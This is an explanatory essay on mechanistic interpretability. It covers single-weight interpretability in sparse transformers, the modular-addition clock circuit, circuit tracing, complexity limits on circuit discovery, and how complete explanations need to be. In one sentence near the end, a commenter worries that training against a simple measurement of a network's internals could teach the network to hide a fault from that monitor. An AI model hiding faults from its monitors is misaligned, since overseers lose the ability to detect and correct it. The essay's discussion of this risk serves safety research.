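Work in 2026 has moved from circuits for chosen tasks to the meaning of single weights. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, start from the finding that a component can do different jobs on different kinds of text, so an account based on one task may describe only one of those jobs. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a version for the ICML conference, explains that they used an automated pipeline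 built on a language model to test whether individual weights make sense across everything the transformer was trained on. If the result holds, it answers the worry that the earlier circuits were unusually tidy samples, but a list of what each weight means is still closer to an annotated connectome than to an algorithm.

### A narrow task, a known input and a theory

Researchers can narrow what a network has to handle by training it on a single task. In a well-known case from 2023, Neel Nanda and his colleagues trained a small transformer on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour clock. The network learned to represent numbers as angles and add them with trigonometric identities.

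On the 12-hour clock, the number *a* becomes the angle A = 30° × a, and *b* becomes B in the same way. The angle of the sum follows from

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

and a matching formula for the sine. For 9 and 5, A is 270° and B is 150°, which add up to 420°, or 60° once a full turn is removed, the angle for 2. To choose an answer, the network can score each candidate *c* by cos(A + B − C), which is 1 for the right answer and less for the rest.

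The nearest wrong answers still score 0.87, which leaves little room for error. If the network also scores each candidate at five times the frequency, so that each hour counts as 150°, the right answer scores 2 in total and the best wrong one scores 1. The trained network combined several frequencies in this way. The barn owl rejects false locations similarly, by comparing time differences across frequency bands.

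This network had nearly everything that made the animal circuits tractable. Its input was a pair of numbers, and an experimenter could test every possible pair. Its only task had a known right answer, and the theory came from trigonometry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite it among the evidence that networks can learn genuine algorithms. Models trained on the whole range of human writing have none of these advantages unless researchers choose a small task to study. Researchers who do so risk missing what a simple test can't reveal, as physiologists did when they used gratings to study the visual cortex.

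Having a theory is also hard. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that the methods that scale to large language models mostly work from the top down. They rely on the assumption that each part of a circuit performs one operation, and they can't reveal a circuit for an algorithm that nobody has written down in advance. Researchers have found unexpected algorithms mainly in toy models. Different analyses can also find different circuits for the same behaviour, so a theory can guide the search but doesn't guarantee a single answer.

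Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing studies language models in commercial use. It describes a network's activity in terms of features that are rarely active and traces how these affect one another on a given text. Gao and colleagues object that such methods produce readable circuits by abstracting away computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may partly reflect the abstraction. According to the replication, the traced circuits are probably more faithful than the pruned ones, because the method doesn't optimise them to get the right answer, but somebody should check this.

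### How many experiments would a complete account need?

Ramaswamy (2019) argued in *An Algorithmic Barrier to Neural Circuit Understanding* that even perfect access to an animal's neural circuits might not be enough if a complete account required too many experiments. The argument also applies to artificial networks.

Ramaswamy considers an animal performing one behaviour and an experimenter who can silence or stimulate any set of neurons and see whether the behaviour survives. A set of neurons is sufficient if the behaviour persists when every other neuron is silent. Ramaswamy proves that, unless P = NP, no general method can find the smallest sufficient set in every case, or always answer five related questions, without a number of experiments that grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If P = NP, hundreds of computational problems that have resisted decades of work would have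 fast solutions, and most computer scientists doubt this.

A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard, even when a worm with 302 neurons has 2³⁰², or about 10⁹¹, possible sets of neurons. Navigation software quickly finds the shortest route between two towns, though a road network can contain exponentially many. Ramaswamy therefore proves hardness by giving a recipe for turning any instance of a known hard problem into a neural circuit, so that a quick way of answering the question about circuits would also solve the hard problem.

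The result would hold even if researchers had the complete connectome or an exact simulation of the circuit, so better access to artificial networks doesn't avoid it. That access does remove a more practical limit. Ramaswamy notes that most animals of interest have more neurons than there are seconds in their lives. A person with 100 billion neurons lives for about 2.5 billion seconds, so at one experiment per second there would not be time to silence each neuron once. Researchers can run many copies of an artificial network at the same time, which makes one experiment per unit realistic for many networks.

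In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) found that many natural questions about circuits in artificial networks are intractable in general, and that even approximating the answers can be intractable. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) proves that no algorithm can solve its version of the problem in every case. For a system that can take only finitely many values, such as a network on a digital computer, an algorithm does exist but may be impractically slow. The proof depends on a model of computation without that limit.

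The usual reply is that these are worst-case results, which prove that some circuits are hard to analyse, though real circuits may be easier. Ramaswamy accepts this but warns that his hard examples are rather simple, since they only map a stimulus to a response.

The history of the six animal circuits suggests a better reply. Nobody explained them by answering Ramaswamy's questions. Physiologists studying the fly asked which cell supplies a delayed signal, rather than looking for the smallest set of neurons that lets the fly follow a moving scene. Ramaswamy himself recommends fitting the questions to the kind of circuit, although he expects this to require a lot of theory.

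Some weaker questions take few experiments to answer in any circuit. Ramaswamy describes one that would take about 40 in a brain of 100 billion neurons. A halving search shows how so few can be enough. An experimenter arranges the neurons in a row and silences the first half. If the behaviour persists, the experimenter also silences half of the remainder, and if it doesn't, restores half of those just silenced. After about 37 steps, the search reaches a point where silencing one more neuron abolishes the behaviour. The neurons still active are sufficient for the behaviour, and at least one of them is necessary for the set to be sufficient. The set may contain billions of neurons that contribute nothing, so identifying it is far from explaining the behaviour.

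Practical methods look for a good circuit rather than the best one. The pruning method of Gao and colleagues gives every node an adjustable switch and tunes all the switches together instead of testing sets of nodes one by one. This leaves a few unnecessary nodes for the researchers to remove by hand. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) infers circuits without the interventions that earlier methods rely on, and the computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places in the network that the researcher chooses to include. It assumes that signals pass only from earlier layers to later ones, which is guaranteed in these networks but rarely true in a brain. Avoiding interventions saves time, but the replication's results show why a circuit found quickly still needs testing.

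### How complete should an explanation be?

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for a full account of a network or for a simpler model that is good enough for a purpose. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers who developed the sparse-weight transformers, defends aiming for a full account. He compares studying a network from the outside to debugging a program by printing messages from it, where each experiment gives only a few bits of information and the overall picture can mislead. Opening the program in a debugger often reveals several wrong assumptions at once. He also expects future AI systems to differ greatly from current ones, and thinks that people who know why a method works are more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

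The essay argues that the field can measure its progress, and compares a 2022 circuit with circuits from sparse models as an example. The 2022 circuit explained how a language model identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. It had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, and left out the layers of neurons. The sparse models do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The essay acknowledges that the comparison isn't quite fair, because the 2022 circuit came from an existing model and the newer ones from models built to be readable. It also notes that every current method scores zero on the strictest tests.

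A commenter on the essay thinks full understanding is unattainable, because the world is very detailed, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and a human mind can't hold it all. Answering one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because being certain of an answer requires showing that nothing elsewhere in the network could overturn it. In practice, networks also contain parts that compensate when others are damaged and parts that work against the rest, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret.

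The case for simpler models starts from the same observation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a saying that one can interpret a neural network only "at a given scale of precision". Guaranteeing that a system is safe requires a finer account than monitoring it. Ayonrinde and colleagues add that some facts exist only at a coarse scale. Flocking birds follow rules such as steering towards the average heading of their neighbours, and nobody could discover that rule by examining one bird. Hassenstein and Reichardt's detector is a good precedent from neuroscience, since it predicted how flies turn decades before anyone recorded from a T4 cell.

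However, a coarse model can fail without warning. For example, choosing the pronoun opposite to the second person's sex works for every pair of opposite sexes and fails for the others. Another commenter worries that if developers use a simple measurement of a network's internals to improve it, training might hide a fault from the measurement instead of removing it. This commenter thinks a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would make the cause easier to correct.

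Both camps depend on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that let a network handle new cases. They argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless this is true. Even a small network's algorithm can be hard to find. In January 2026, researchers released AlgZoo, a collection of networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters that were still uninterpreted.

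A mathematician who commented on the essay raised the possibility that each small region of a network's possible inputs has a good explanation but no single explanation covers them all. Neither side had addressed this. If it is true, researchers could explain how a network handles quotation marks, brackets and pronouns one at a time and still not know which explanation applies to an input they hadn't tried.
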